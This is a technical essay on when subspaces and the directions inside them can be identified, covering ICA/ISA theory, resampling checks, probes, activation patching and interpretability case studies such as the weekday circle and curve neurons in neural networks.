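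Suppose a two-dimensional block is sampled equally often from two environments, A and B. In both, its coordinates are independent Gaussians with mean zero. Their variances are 1.6 and 0.4 in A, and 0.4 and 1.6 in B. In the pooled data, the coordinates are uncorrelated and each has variance 1, but they are dependent, because the average of S₁²S₂² is 0.64 and independence would make it 1. The pooled distribution is irreducible.

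Within environment A, rotating the axes by t gives a covariance of size 0.6 sin 2t. The original axes are therefore the only ones, up to order and sign, that are uncorrelated within each environment. This method fails if both variances are 1.6 in environment A and 0.4 in environment B. The coordinates are still dependent overall and independent given u, but the distribution in each environment is a round Gaussian, so every rotated pair of coordinates is also independent within each environment.

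We need at least three environments to test the assumption that such axes exist, because we can always make two covariance matrices diagonal at once. For example, if the third environment's covariance matrix in the original white coordinates had variances of 1 and a covariance of 0.5, no basis would give uncorrelated coordinates in all three environments.

The same reasoning applies to a recording whose covariance changes between stretches of time. Lahat, Cardoso and Messer (2012), in *Identifiability of second-order multidimensional ICA*, derived necessary and sufficient conditions for identifying subspaces from such data. Lahat and Jutten rederive this result by giving every dataset in joint ISA the same mixing matrix. Identification fails only if the same invertible matrix Φ transforms the covariance of one block into that of another in every stretch. As before, the result does not fix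 the axes inside the subspaces.

When the mixing is nonlinear, auxiliary variables can identify single coordinates only under stronger assumptions. *Generalizing Nonlinear ICA Beyond Structural Sparsity* divides the sources into those whose distribution changes with u and those whose distribution does not. If there are n changing sources, three of its theorems give the following results:

| Assumption about the changing sources | Values of u required | What is identifiable |
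|---|---|---|
| Any dependence among them | n + 1 | the whole group, up to an invertible map |
| Separate blocks, independent given u | 2n + 1 | each block, up to order and an invertible map |
| All sources independent given u | 2n + 1 | each source, up to order and an invertible function |

The theorems also require these values of u to change the distributions in sufficiently different ways. The last two rows need the same number of environments, so the extra precision comes from assuming that single sources are independent given u. If the analyst assumed only independence between blocks, more environments would not fix the axes, because a change of basis inside a block preserves that independence in every environment.

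For two sources, five values of u meet the requirement of sufficient change only if they produce four linearly independent changes in the first and second derivatives of the log densities. The theorem does not cover Gaussian sources with mean zero, however many environments there are, because these derivatives change only through the two variances. The requirement can be met if the means change too. The linear example above needed only two environments because linearity rules out most alternative solutions.

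### Non-negative coordinates

A distribution's shape can fix the axes if it has a corner. Suppose all coordinates of a block are non-negative, and some observations lie arbitrarily close to each axis. The observations then fill a cone whose edges point along the columns of the mixing matrix. Any other solution that meets both assumptions has the same edges, so only the order and positive scale of the columns remain free. In two dimensions, an analyst can find the edges by taking the observations with the smallest and largest angles.

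For example, suppose a block is uniform over the triangle with corners (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1). Its coordinates are dependent, because their sum is never more than 1, but the two edges that meet at the origin lie along the axes and so identify them. This works only if the analyst knows where the origin is. Subtracting the mean, as whitening does, removes the information about which corner was at the origin. A linear map can move any corner of a centred triangle to any other, so three pairs of axes become equally plausible.

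Non-negativity alone does not fix the axes if the observations stay away from them. If all observations lie between 20 and 70 degrees, we can turn a perpendicular pair of axes by up to 20 degrees in either direction and keep all coordinates non-negative. Noise and outliers also cause problems because the edges depend on the most extreme observations.

In three or more dimensions, a cone can have more edges than there are dimensions. Suppose the edges run along

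(1, 0, 1), (−1, 0, 1), (0, 1, 1) and (0, −1, 1).

The shape determines all four directions, but a basis can include only three. If the analyst leaves out (−1, 0, 1), an observation along that edge has coordinates −1, 1 and 1 in the other three directions. By symmetry, omitting any other edge causes the same problem, so no three edges give non-negative coordinates for all observations.

### Sparse coordinates

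Sparse coordinates are often exactly or nearly zero. If only one coordinate of a two-dimensional block is nonzero at a time, the observations lie on two crossing lines, which are the axes up to order, sign and scale. An analyst can find them by rotating the axes of the whitened coordinates to minimise the average sum of the coordinates' absolute values.

For a point at distance 1 on one of the lines, this sum is |cos t| + |sin t|. It is 1 at the correct angle and 1.41 when the axes are 45 degrees off. For a uniform ring of radius 1, the average is 1.27 at every angle, so sparsity does not select any axes.

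A plane can also contain more than two such lines. Suppose observations at distance 1 from the centre lie on three lines 60 degrees apart, equally often on each. A pair of perpendicular axes can line up with only one of these lines at a time. The average sum of the coordinates' absolute values is lowest, at 1.24, when an axis lies along one of the lines, and highest, at 1.29, halfway between two such positions. Three bases therefore tie for the lowest value. A dictionary with one direction for each line would need only one nonzero coefficient per observation, but it would contain three directions for a two-dimensional space.

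A plane can contain any number of lines through the centre, so sparsity may identify many directions without identifying a basis. An algorithm that must return two perpendicular axes will then omit most of those directions.

Structural Sparsity, the condition in the title of the work on nonlinear ICA, instead restricts which sources affect which measurements. For every source, some set of measurements must have only that source in common. A source can satisfy this even if it is never zero. The theorems for mixed models apply the condition only to the independent sources that do not change with u, so it does not fix the axes inside a block that changes with u.

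### Measuring the spread of the angle

An analyst can test how firmly the data fix an axis by repeating the analysis on resampled data. Meinecke and colleagues propose the following procedure for ICA:

1. Fit the model and express the data in the estimated source coordinates.
2. Create new datasets by drawing N samples with replacement from the N original ones, and whiten each new dataset.
3. Run the same algorithm on each. It returns a rotation relative to the original axes.
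4. For every pair of axes i and j, calculate the variance of the rotation angle in their plane.
5. Take the largest variance among the planes that contain axis i as the uncertainty of that axis.

If all angles in a plane were equally likely, the matched axes would differ by anything from −45 to 45 degrees, with a standard deviation of 26 degrees. A round block should come fairly close to this spread, but it may fall short because the new datasets share the chance irregularities of the original sample. For the stretched disc with variances of 4 and 1, the spread should be only about 0.3 degrees with 10,000 samples.

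Resampling must preserve the information that the method uses. For lagged covariances, Meinecke and colleagues therefore draw each sample together with the later sample it is paired with.

They tested the procedure on a mixture of two audio signals, one channel of uniform noise and two of Gaussian noise. JADE, which uses fourth-order cumulants, gave reliable axes for the audio and the uniform noise. TDSEP, which uses lagged covariances, gave reliable axes only for the audio, because none of the noise channels had any time structure. For the audio signals, though, TDSEP was far more accurate, with errors of about 0.0001 radians compared with about 0.15 for JADE. Using TDSEP for the audio and then JADE on what remained gave the best result.

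The angles can also show which axes belong to the same block. If two axes rotate freely into each other but stay nearly perpendicular to the others, their plane is stable even though the individual axes are not. In a later article, Meinecke, Ziehe and colleagues report that resampling can find stable multidimensional components as well as one-dimensional ones.

A small spread does not prove that the analyst has found an axis. The principal axes of the stretched disc are stable, but they change if we measure one coordinate in different units. Starting every run from the same axes, as NDM does, can also make the axes appear stable. The analyst should therefore use random starting rotations and also check the result against information the fit did not use, such as another lag, a third environment or a third dataset. If lag one gives an axis at 0 degrees and lag two gives one at 30 degrees, each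 with a spread of 2 degrees, both results are repeatable but the two lags have no axes in common.

An analyst also cannot tell what an axis means from its stability. Meinecke and colleagues analysed magnetic recordings of a person's brain activity, recorded while 30-second periods of music and silence alternated. JADE found no stable components, and TDSEP found three. One was a slow drift, one was a measurement artefact, and one followed the music, with a correlation of 0.7. All three had low uncertainty, so the analyst needed the known timing of the music to identify the third as a response to it.

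## Reading individual directions inside a network's multidimensional features

The brain recordings showed that a stable axis can still have no known meaning. With neural networks, it may also be unclear whether the network uses the axis. People who name a direction inside a recovered subspace rely on four kinds of evidence, which support different claims.

| Evidence about a direction v | What it supports | What it leaves open |
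|---|---|---|
| An algorithm returned v as an axis | v lies in the subspace | everything else about v |
| v separates a label | activations carry information about the label along v | whether the network uses this information |
| Later weights or neurons read along v | these components respond to the subspace through v | whether their response affects the output |
| A change along v changes behaviour | the network responds to this change | whether such changes occur on ordinary inputs |

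We can't conclude anything about the network just from the algorithm returning v as an axis. If the algorithm's objective has the same value in every basis of the subspace, any conclusion we drew from v being an axis would also apply to every other unit vector in the subspace. If the objective scores single coordinates, v may have a statistical property such as high kurtosis, but later layers don't necessarily respond to it.

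Labels, weights and changes in behaviour bring in information from outside the subspace, so they can single out a direction when independence cannot.

### Probes on all coordinates and on a few

A probe is a simple model trained to predict a label from activations. *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training* (Gupte, Cai and colleagues, 2026) explains why rotating a basis affects some probes but not others. It uses a linear autoencoder as a simplified SAE. The columns of W are an orthonormal basis of a subspace, and z contains an activation's coordinates in that basis. An orthogonal matrix Q gives another basis W′ = WQ, with coordinates z′ = Qᵀz. The reconstruction stays the same, as with any rotation inside a subspace.

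A linear probe on all the coordinates predicts aᵀz. In the new basis, a probe with weights Qᵀa makes the same prediction:

(Qᵀa)ᵀz′ = aᵀQQᵀz = aᵀz.

This doesn't work for a probe restricted to a few coordinates, because Qᵀa may have many nonzero entries even if a has only one. Suppose a 16-dimensional subspace has white coordinates and the label equals the first one. A rotation can spread that coordinate equally over all 16 new ones. A probe on any single new coordinate then explains 1/16 of the label's variance, a probe on five explains 5/16, and a probe on all 16 explains all of it.

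Gupte and colleagues trained five generations of language models, each on text written by the previous one, and compared them with models trained equally long on real text. For Pythia-160M, fine-tuning the original SAE on each new generation largely restored its reconstruction. Probes on all its latents then did about as well as in the comparison model, but probes on the best one, two or five latents remained worse. For Gemma-2-2B, fine-tuning largely restored the performance of probes on a few latents, and two intervention tests gave mixed results.

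The rotation argument shows how Pythia's pattern could arise, but it doesn't show that a rotation caused it. A real SAE has more latents than dimensions and a nonlinear encoder, so an arbitrary rotation of its latents would usually damage the reconstruction.

A sparse probe that succeeds therefore shows that a particular basis concentrates the information about a label. A full probe shows that the subspace contains the information, and its weights also define a direction that does not depend on the basis. However, the direction that best measures a label usually differs from the direction in which activations shift as the label changes. For example, if a block has covariance diag(4, 1) and both coordinates have the same covariance with the label, activations shift along (1, 1), but the weights of the best linear probe are proportional to (1/4, 1) because the probe divides by the variances.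 These directions are 31 degrees apart, so an analyst who names a direction after a label should say which one they mean.

Neither kind of probe shows that the network uses the information. Engels and colleagues found circular representations of days and months in GPT-2, but the model correctly answered only 8 of 49 questions such as "Two days from Monday is" and 10 of 144 similar questions about months, which is about as many as it would get right by guessing.

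### Moving a point on the weekday circle

Mistral 7B answered 31 of the 49 questions about days and 125 of the 144 about months. Llama 3 8B answered 29 and 143. Engels and colleagues tested whether these two models use their circles by changing the starting day or month inside the network:

1. They took the activations at the token that names the starting day and kept the five leading principal components.
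2. They fitted a linear map from these components to a circle, with day k at an angle of 360k/7 degrees.
3. For each question, they set the two circle coordinates to the position of another day and everything else to its average over all the questions.
4. They compared the logits, the scores the model gives to possible next tokens, of the original answer and of the answer for the new day.

With six other days for each question, this made 294 interventions on days, and there were 1,584 on months. In the early layers of both models, the change had almost the same effect as replacing the entire activation with one from a question about the other day or month, and it usually worked better than replacing the five principal components. The effect fell off around layers 15 to 17, where the model copies the starting day to the last token of the question.

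The circle can also be fitted inside a plane found by clustering SAE latents, as Engels and colleagues did at layer 8 of Mistral. The probe fitted in that plane raised the new answer's logit above the old one's by 2.01 on average. For an ordinary probe, fitted to the layer's activations, the difference was 2.58. When they used both layer-8 probes at layer 6, the ordinary probe no longer raised the new answer's logit above the old one's, but the probe in the SAE plane still did, by 2.32.

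These experiments changed a position in a plane, which means both coordinates at once, so their result does not depend on the basis.

If we change one coordinate at a time, which one seems to control the day depends on the basis. Suppose the model responds only to the angle, and we want to move day 0 at (1, 0) to day 1 at (0.62, 0.78). Replacing only the first coordinate gives (0.62, 0), which is still at day 0's angle. Replacing only the second gives (1, 0.78), which is at 38 degrees, closer to day 1 (51 degrees) than to day 0. If we turn the axes so that the second one passes through day 1, day 0 becomes (0.78, 0.62) and day 1 becomes (0, 1). Replacing only the first coordinate then gives (0, 0.62), exactly at day 1's angle, while replacing only the second leaves the point closer to day 0.

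The assumption about angles comes from another experiment by Engels and colleagues. At layer 5 of Mistral, they tried 100 angles at radii from 0 to 2 and recorded the model's top answer. They concluded that the angle encodes the day.

### What the model does with the circle

The interventions show that the model gets the starting day from the circle, but not that it adds days by rotating around it. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) found a different method in the closely related Llama-3.1-8B. For "six months after August", the model first adds 6 and 8 as ordinary numbers and later converts the sum, 14, to February.

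They located this step with distributed alignment search, which trains a small subspace so that copying its contents from one question to another changes the answer as a proposed algorithm predicts. At the last token, the starting month and the number of months to add were both available just before layer 18's MLP (the part of the layer that contains its neurons). Just after the MLP, copying the starting month worked about 80 percentage points less often, and the answer had become available. But probes found no reliable circle for the answer at that token until layers 22 to 25.

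Feucht and colleagues then copied activations between different kinds of question. Copying from "6+8=" into a question about months tended to produce February. Copying from a question about August into an addition problem produced 14, or sometimes 114. The model had often computed the right sum even when it gave the wrong month.

They traced the addition to 28 neurons, about 0.2% of those in the MLP. Each cluster of these neurons computes the sum modulo one number, such as 2, 5 or 10, rather than 7 or 12. Every neuron adds a multiple of its own fixed output vector to the activation, and this vector lies mostly in the plane that represents the sum modulo its cluster's number. The weights therefore provide directions that an analyst could not have found from the circle of months alone.

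### Seven spokes

Engels and colleagues also argued that the weekday circle is continuous. At layer 30 of Mistral, "very early on Monday" lay closer to Sunday than "very late on Monday" did, which suggests that angles between days represent times of day. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim tested this in *Spokes, not a Ring* (2026) and found that the days behave more like seven separate states.

They averaged the layer 2 activations of Llama-3.1-8B for each day of the week, drew a smooth ring through the seven averages, and moved the activation around the ring in equal steps. The model's output changed slowly near each day and quickly in between. They also measured how strongly small changes at layer 2 affect layer 28. Sensitivity had seven minima, one at each day, and these minima extended outwards from the ring like the spokes of a wheel. Mistral-7B-v0.1 showed the same pattern for changes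 in every direction, while in GPT-2 XL it was clearest for changes along the ring.

Separate words for the seven days could have produced this pattern at the output, so Gupta and colleagues removed the logits of all words for days and measured again. The effect shrank but did not disappear.

In sentences of the form "It was {time} on {day}", 99.8% of the variation between average activations for different hours was outside the weekday plane. Inside the plane, times shifted the angle by at most 6.3 degrees, whereas neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", shifted it by similar amounts.

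They then asked the model to complete sentences such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around". Moving the activation along the ring hardly changed the predicted hour, but moving it the same distance along the off-ring part of the late-minus-early difference changed it by one to two hours. They used a random direction as a control. The late-minus-early direction is a good candidate for a name because it separates examples with different labels and has a suitable effect on behaviour.

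Continuity may also depend on the layer. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* reports smooth changes in word probabilities as activations move between the average positions of neighbouring days. Gupta and colleagues also found a smoother response when they intervened at layer 28, close to the output. A smooth response at that layer is weak evidence that the model represents times between days, because the network has few layers left to process the changed activation.

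The spokes support naming seven directions in the plane, one for each day. They are consistent with the results of the experiment with angles and radii, in which distance from the centre had little effect on the answer. But they are not evidence for any particular pair of perpendicular axes, so calling the first principal component "the weekend direction", for example, would need separate evidence.

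### Neurons along the curve manifold

InceptionV1, an image-recognition network, has a well-known group of neurons that detect curves, each responding most strongly to a certain orientation. Fel and colleagues found that these neurons all read from one continuous manifold, a curved, low-dimensional set of activations. The original neurons left gaps in the range of orientations. Latents from an SAE filled most of the gaps, but each covered only a narrow range. A single BSF block, with 16 dimensions available, stayed active at every orientation.

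Fel and colleagues showed the network synthetic curves at every orientation θ and recorded the block's contribution m(θ). They split it into waves:

m(θ) = m₀ + Σ (p_ω cos ωθ + q_ω sin ωθ), for ω = 1, 2, 3, …

For each ω, the vectors p_ω and q_ω span a plane, in which the contribution goes around ω times as the curve makes one full turn. The first three planes contain 59%, 18% and 12% of the variance. The position in the first plane distinguishes all orientations, while the position in the second repeats every 180 degrees and the position in the third every 120 degrees.

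A neuron with direction v responds to the block according to the inner product v·m(θ), before any nonlinearity. If the neuron belongs to the same layer as the block, v is the neuron's own axis in activation space. If it belongs to the next layer, v contains its input weights. Either way, the response has the form

v·m(θ) = c + Σ r_ω cos(ωθ − φ_ω),

and it does not change if we rotate the basis of the block. The neuron's direction determines which orientation it prefers and how selective it is. With only the first wave, the response drops to half its maximum 60 degrees from the preferred orientation. With equal amounts of the first three waves, it does so after about 29 degrees. Earlier researchers had noticed that some curve neurons respond equally to a curve and to the same curve turned by 180 degrees. According to Fel and colleagues, those neurons read from the second plane.

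Given only the subspace, any of its directions could serve as an axis, but the neurons single out certain ones. These directions don't have to be perpendicular, and there can be more of them than the subspace has dimensions. Measuring θ from a different starting orientation rotates p_ω and q_ω within their plane but leaves the plane unchanged, so the waves don't determine axes either.

Tuning curves show which orientations a neuron responds to. To show that its response helps the network recognise objects, an analyst would have to change the response and observe the network's output.

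### Concept subspaces in in-context learning

In-context learning means that a model works out a task from examples in its prompt, without any change to its weights. Tang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Learning Operates as Concept Subspace Learning*, study a simple mathematical version. In task t, the model sees inputs x and labels

yₜ = ⟨Uβₜ, x⟩ + noise.

All tasks share the matrix U, whose r perpendicular unit columns span the concept subspace. Each task t has its own vector βₜ of r numbers.

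By their definition, the span of U is identifiable up to rotation if every other matrix Ũ of the same kind that gives the same linear predictors for all tasks has the same span. Then Ũ = UR for some orthogonal matrix R, and the task vectors for Ũ are Rᵀβₜ.

Their proposition states that the subspace is identifiable in this sense under three conditions. We know the covariance Λ of the inputs, and it is invertible. The noise is uncorrelated with the inputs within each task. And the vectors βₜ span all r dimensions. The proof takes two lines. Averaging the input times the label within a task gives

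E[x yₜ] = ΛUβₜ.

Multiplying by Λ⁻¹ leaves Uβₜ, and by the third condition these vectors span the same subspace as U.

Unlike the ISA theorem, this requires knowing which examples belong to which task, but it doesn't require anything to be non-Gaussian or independent. The inputs in this model are Gaussian, so ISA could not find the subspace from them. If we pool the tasks and βₜ averages to zero, the average of x times y is also zero, so it contains no information about the subspace.

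The proof determines the subspace and also the vector Uβₜ for every task, whichever basis we choose. The direction for task 3 therefore has a definite meaning in this model, even though the third coordinate of the concept subspace depends on the basis.

Tang and colleagues then looked for such a subspace in Llama-3-8B, using 34 relations such as country to capital. They selected the directions at layer 30 whose activations varied most strongly with the target labels, which gave 73 of 4,096 dimensions. In prompts whose examples no longer showed a consistent relation, they replaced parts of the activation with values from intact prompts:

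| Part replaced | Accuracy | Share of the gap recovered |
|---|---|---|
| nothing | 40.0% | 0% |
| entire activation | 65.5% | 98.1% |
| 73-dimensional subspace | 60.5% | 78.8% |
| the other 4,023 dimensions | 40.0% | 0% |

Intact prompts gave 66.0%. In another test, the subspace made the model follow a different relation in 58.8% of cases, compared with 2.3% for a random subspace of the same size and 3.3% for one taken from unrelated relations.

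The experiment replaces the whole subspace, so it does not support claims about any individual axis among the 73. It may not isolate the task either. Layer 30 is near the end of a 32-layer model, and the replacement values come from an intact prompt with the same query, so the subspace could contain the answer that prompt produced. Replacing it would then restore accuracy even if the subspace does not represent the task.

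### The patching illusion

Activation patching replaces part of an activation with its value from another input, as in the last experiment. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov et al., 2023) shows that patching along a direction can change the output even if the network does not normally use that direction.

The illusion requires two directions. The first, called causally disconnected, has different values on the two inputs but no effect through the later weights. The second, called dormant, can have an effect through those weights but has nearly the same value on both inputs.

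For example, let the first coordinate be disconnected and the second dormant. Input A has the activation (1, 0) and input B has (−1, 0). Now patch B along the unit vector v = (cos t, sin t). The coordinates of A and B along v differ by 2 cos t, so B becomes

(−1, 0) + 2 cos t · (cos t, sin t) = (cos 2t, sin 2t).

Later weights use only the second coordinate, which is sin 2t. It is zero if v is one of the two original directions and largest at 45 degrees, when v combines them equally. The patch then sets the dormant coordinate to 1, a value it doesn't have on either input.

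If we patch the entire plane instead, B becomes (1, 0) and the output does not change. Patching one direction inside a subspace can therefore have an effect that patching the whole subspace does not. An analyst who searches a subspace for the direction with the largest patching effect might find such a direction and name it.

One way to check for the illusion is to patch the larger space and the remaining directions as well. In the example, patching the direction perpendicular to v has the opposite effect, and patching both has none. Tang and colleagues instead found that replacing the entire activation restored accuracy and replacing the other dimensions had no effect. This makes a pure illusion unlikely, though dormant directions could still contribute to the 78.8%. Their test with random subspaces is weaker evidence because it shows that most changes of that size fail, whereas the illusion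 comes from directions found by search.

It also helps to choose the subspace without looking at patching effects. Tang and colleagues chose theirs by its relation to the labels. Huang and Hahn, who also discuss the objection, used NDM to find theirs from activations alone, then replaced all of a subspace's coordinates at once. Engels and colleagues fitted their circle to labels within five high-variance directions, which makes a dormant direction unlikely.

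Distributed alignment search is more likely to pick out an accidental combination of directions, since it chooses a subspace by its patching effect. Feucht and colleagues also found that probes they trained only on addition problems could steer answers about months, days and hours, which an accidental combination would be less likely to do. But this steering required ten times the normal radius on each circle, so it doesn't show that variation of ordinary size has the same effect.

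### Subspaces or directions

Some researchers, including Fel and colleagues, want to make the subspace the basic unit of analysis because the basis inside it is arbitrary. Fel and colleagues also find that blocks describe activations in the vision model DINOv3 more compactly than single directions do. Part of the saving comes from listing which units are active. Choosing 8 of 4,096 three-dimensional blocks takes about 81 bits, while choosing 24 of 12,288 single directions takes about 247. Blocks of two to four dimensions still gave the shortest description after they counted the bits for coordinates and errors. However, a compact description of the activations may not be the one the network uses.

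A first objection is that the neurons' axes are not arbitrary, because a ReLU acts on each neuron separately. It turns (1, −1) into (1, 0), but if we rotate by 45 degrees counterclockwise first and rotate back afterwards, (1, −1) is unchanged. Fel and colleagues reply that studying neurons one at a time gives a fragmented view of the curve manifold and misses what the neurons share. Both points are correct for InceptionV1, since the block explains why the neurons form a family, while individual neurons show which directions in it the network reads.

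Checking an SAE latent's label against examples can show that the label describes the latent correctly, but not that the network has a separate feature matching it. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* argues that latents often tile a manifold, each covering one region, and that different training runs can tile it differently. A latent viewed in isolation may then suggest a meaning that it does not have. For example, "active for curves near 30 degrees" can correctly describe a latent even if the network has no separate feature for that range. The paper also notes that this mismatch is not by itself a reason to reject SAEs, because their latents together can still preserve the geometry.

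In *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders*, Levinson (2026) selected 13 clusters of latents in Gemma-2-9B that seemed to form a triangle or a tetrahedron, and tested whether the joint coordinates inside this shape predicted the next token better than the best single latent did. The joint coordinates predicted better for five of these clusters on at least one of two sets of samples, and for none of three random clusters. For the other eight selected clusters, the test gives no reason to prefer the subspace to its best latent, although a poor fit of the shape could also explain this.

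A third argument for directions is that steering changes behaviour by adding a vector to an activation. But on a curved manifold, the right vector depends on the starting point. If the seven days are evenly spaced on a circle, each step to the next day needs a different vector, because the direction turns by 51 degrees each time. Adding the vector for day 1 to a point at day 0 gives (1.62, 0.78), which is halfway between the two days in angle but 1.8 times as far from the centre as either. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* suggests that single-latent steering is often unreliable because it pushes activations off the manifold in this way.

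This objection does not apply to every kind of steering. An analyst who wants a particular day can replace the position in the plane with that day's position. Gupta and colleagues changed the predicted hour using a single vector, the late-minus-early direction.

Successful steering is also weak evidence that a direction has the meaning someone gave it. Levinson had another language model judge whether steered text matched the intended description. His random clusters scored between 0.15 and 0.36, and his real clusters scored between 0.12 and 0.42.

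The subspace is therefore the right default for describing what a method has recovered, because the method alone often determines nothing smaller. Directions inside the subspace can still be described individually when independent evidence supports them, as it does for the curve neurons and the seven weekday spokes.

### Before naming a direction

For the subspace, an analyst should report:

- the model, layer, token position and inputs, including whether the inputs are only those on which the feature is active;
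- the dimension, the projector and any whitening;
- how closely the subspace agrees between runs with new samples and random starting axes, and whether it splits further;
- the effect of replacing the whole subspace, the remaining dimensions and other subspaces of equal size.

To name a direction v inside it, the analyst should then:

1. Say what selected v, and check whether another starting basis would have given a different direction.
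2. If the name comes from a label, test v on new data against the best probe on the whole subspace, and state whether v measures the label or shows how activations shift with it.
3. If the name implies that the network uses v, identify the weights or neurons that read along it, or change the activation along v and measure the effect.
4. For an intervention, keep the change within the range seen on ordinary inputs, and compare it with equally large changes along other directions in the same subspace.
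5. Make the name no broader than the evidence. "The direction this neuron reads" needs only the weights, but "the direction for Monday" needs both a label and an effect on what the model does with Monday.
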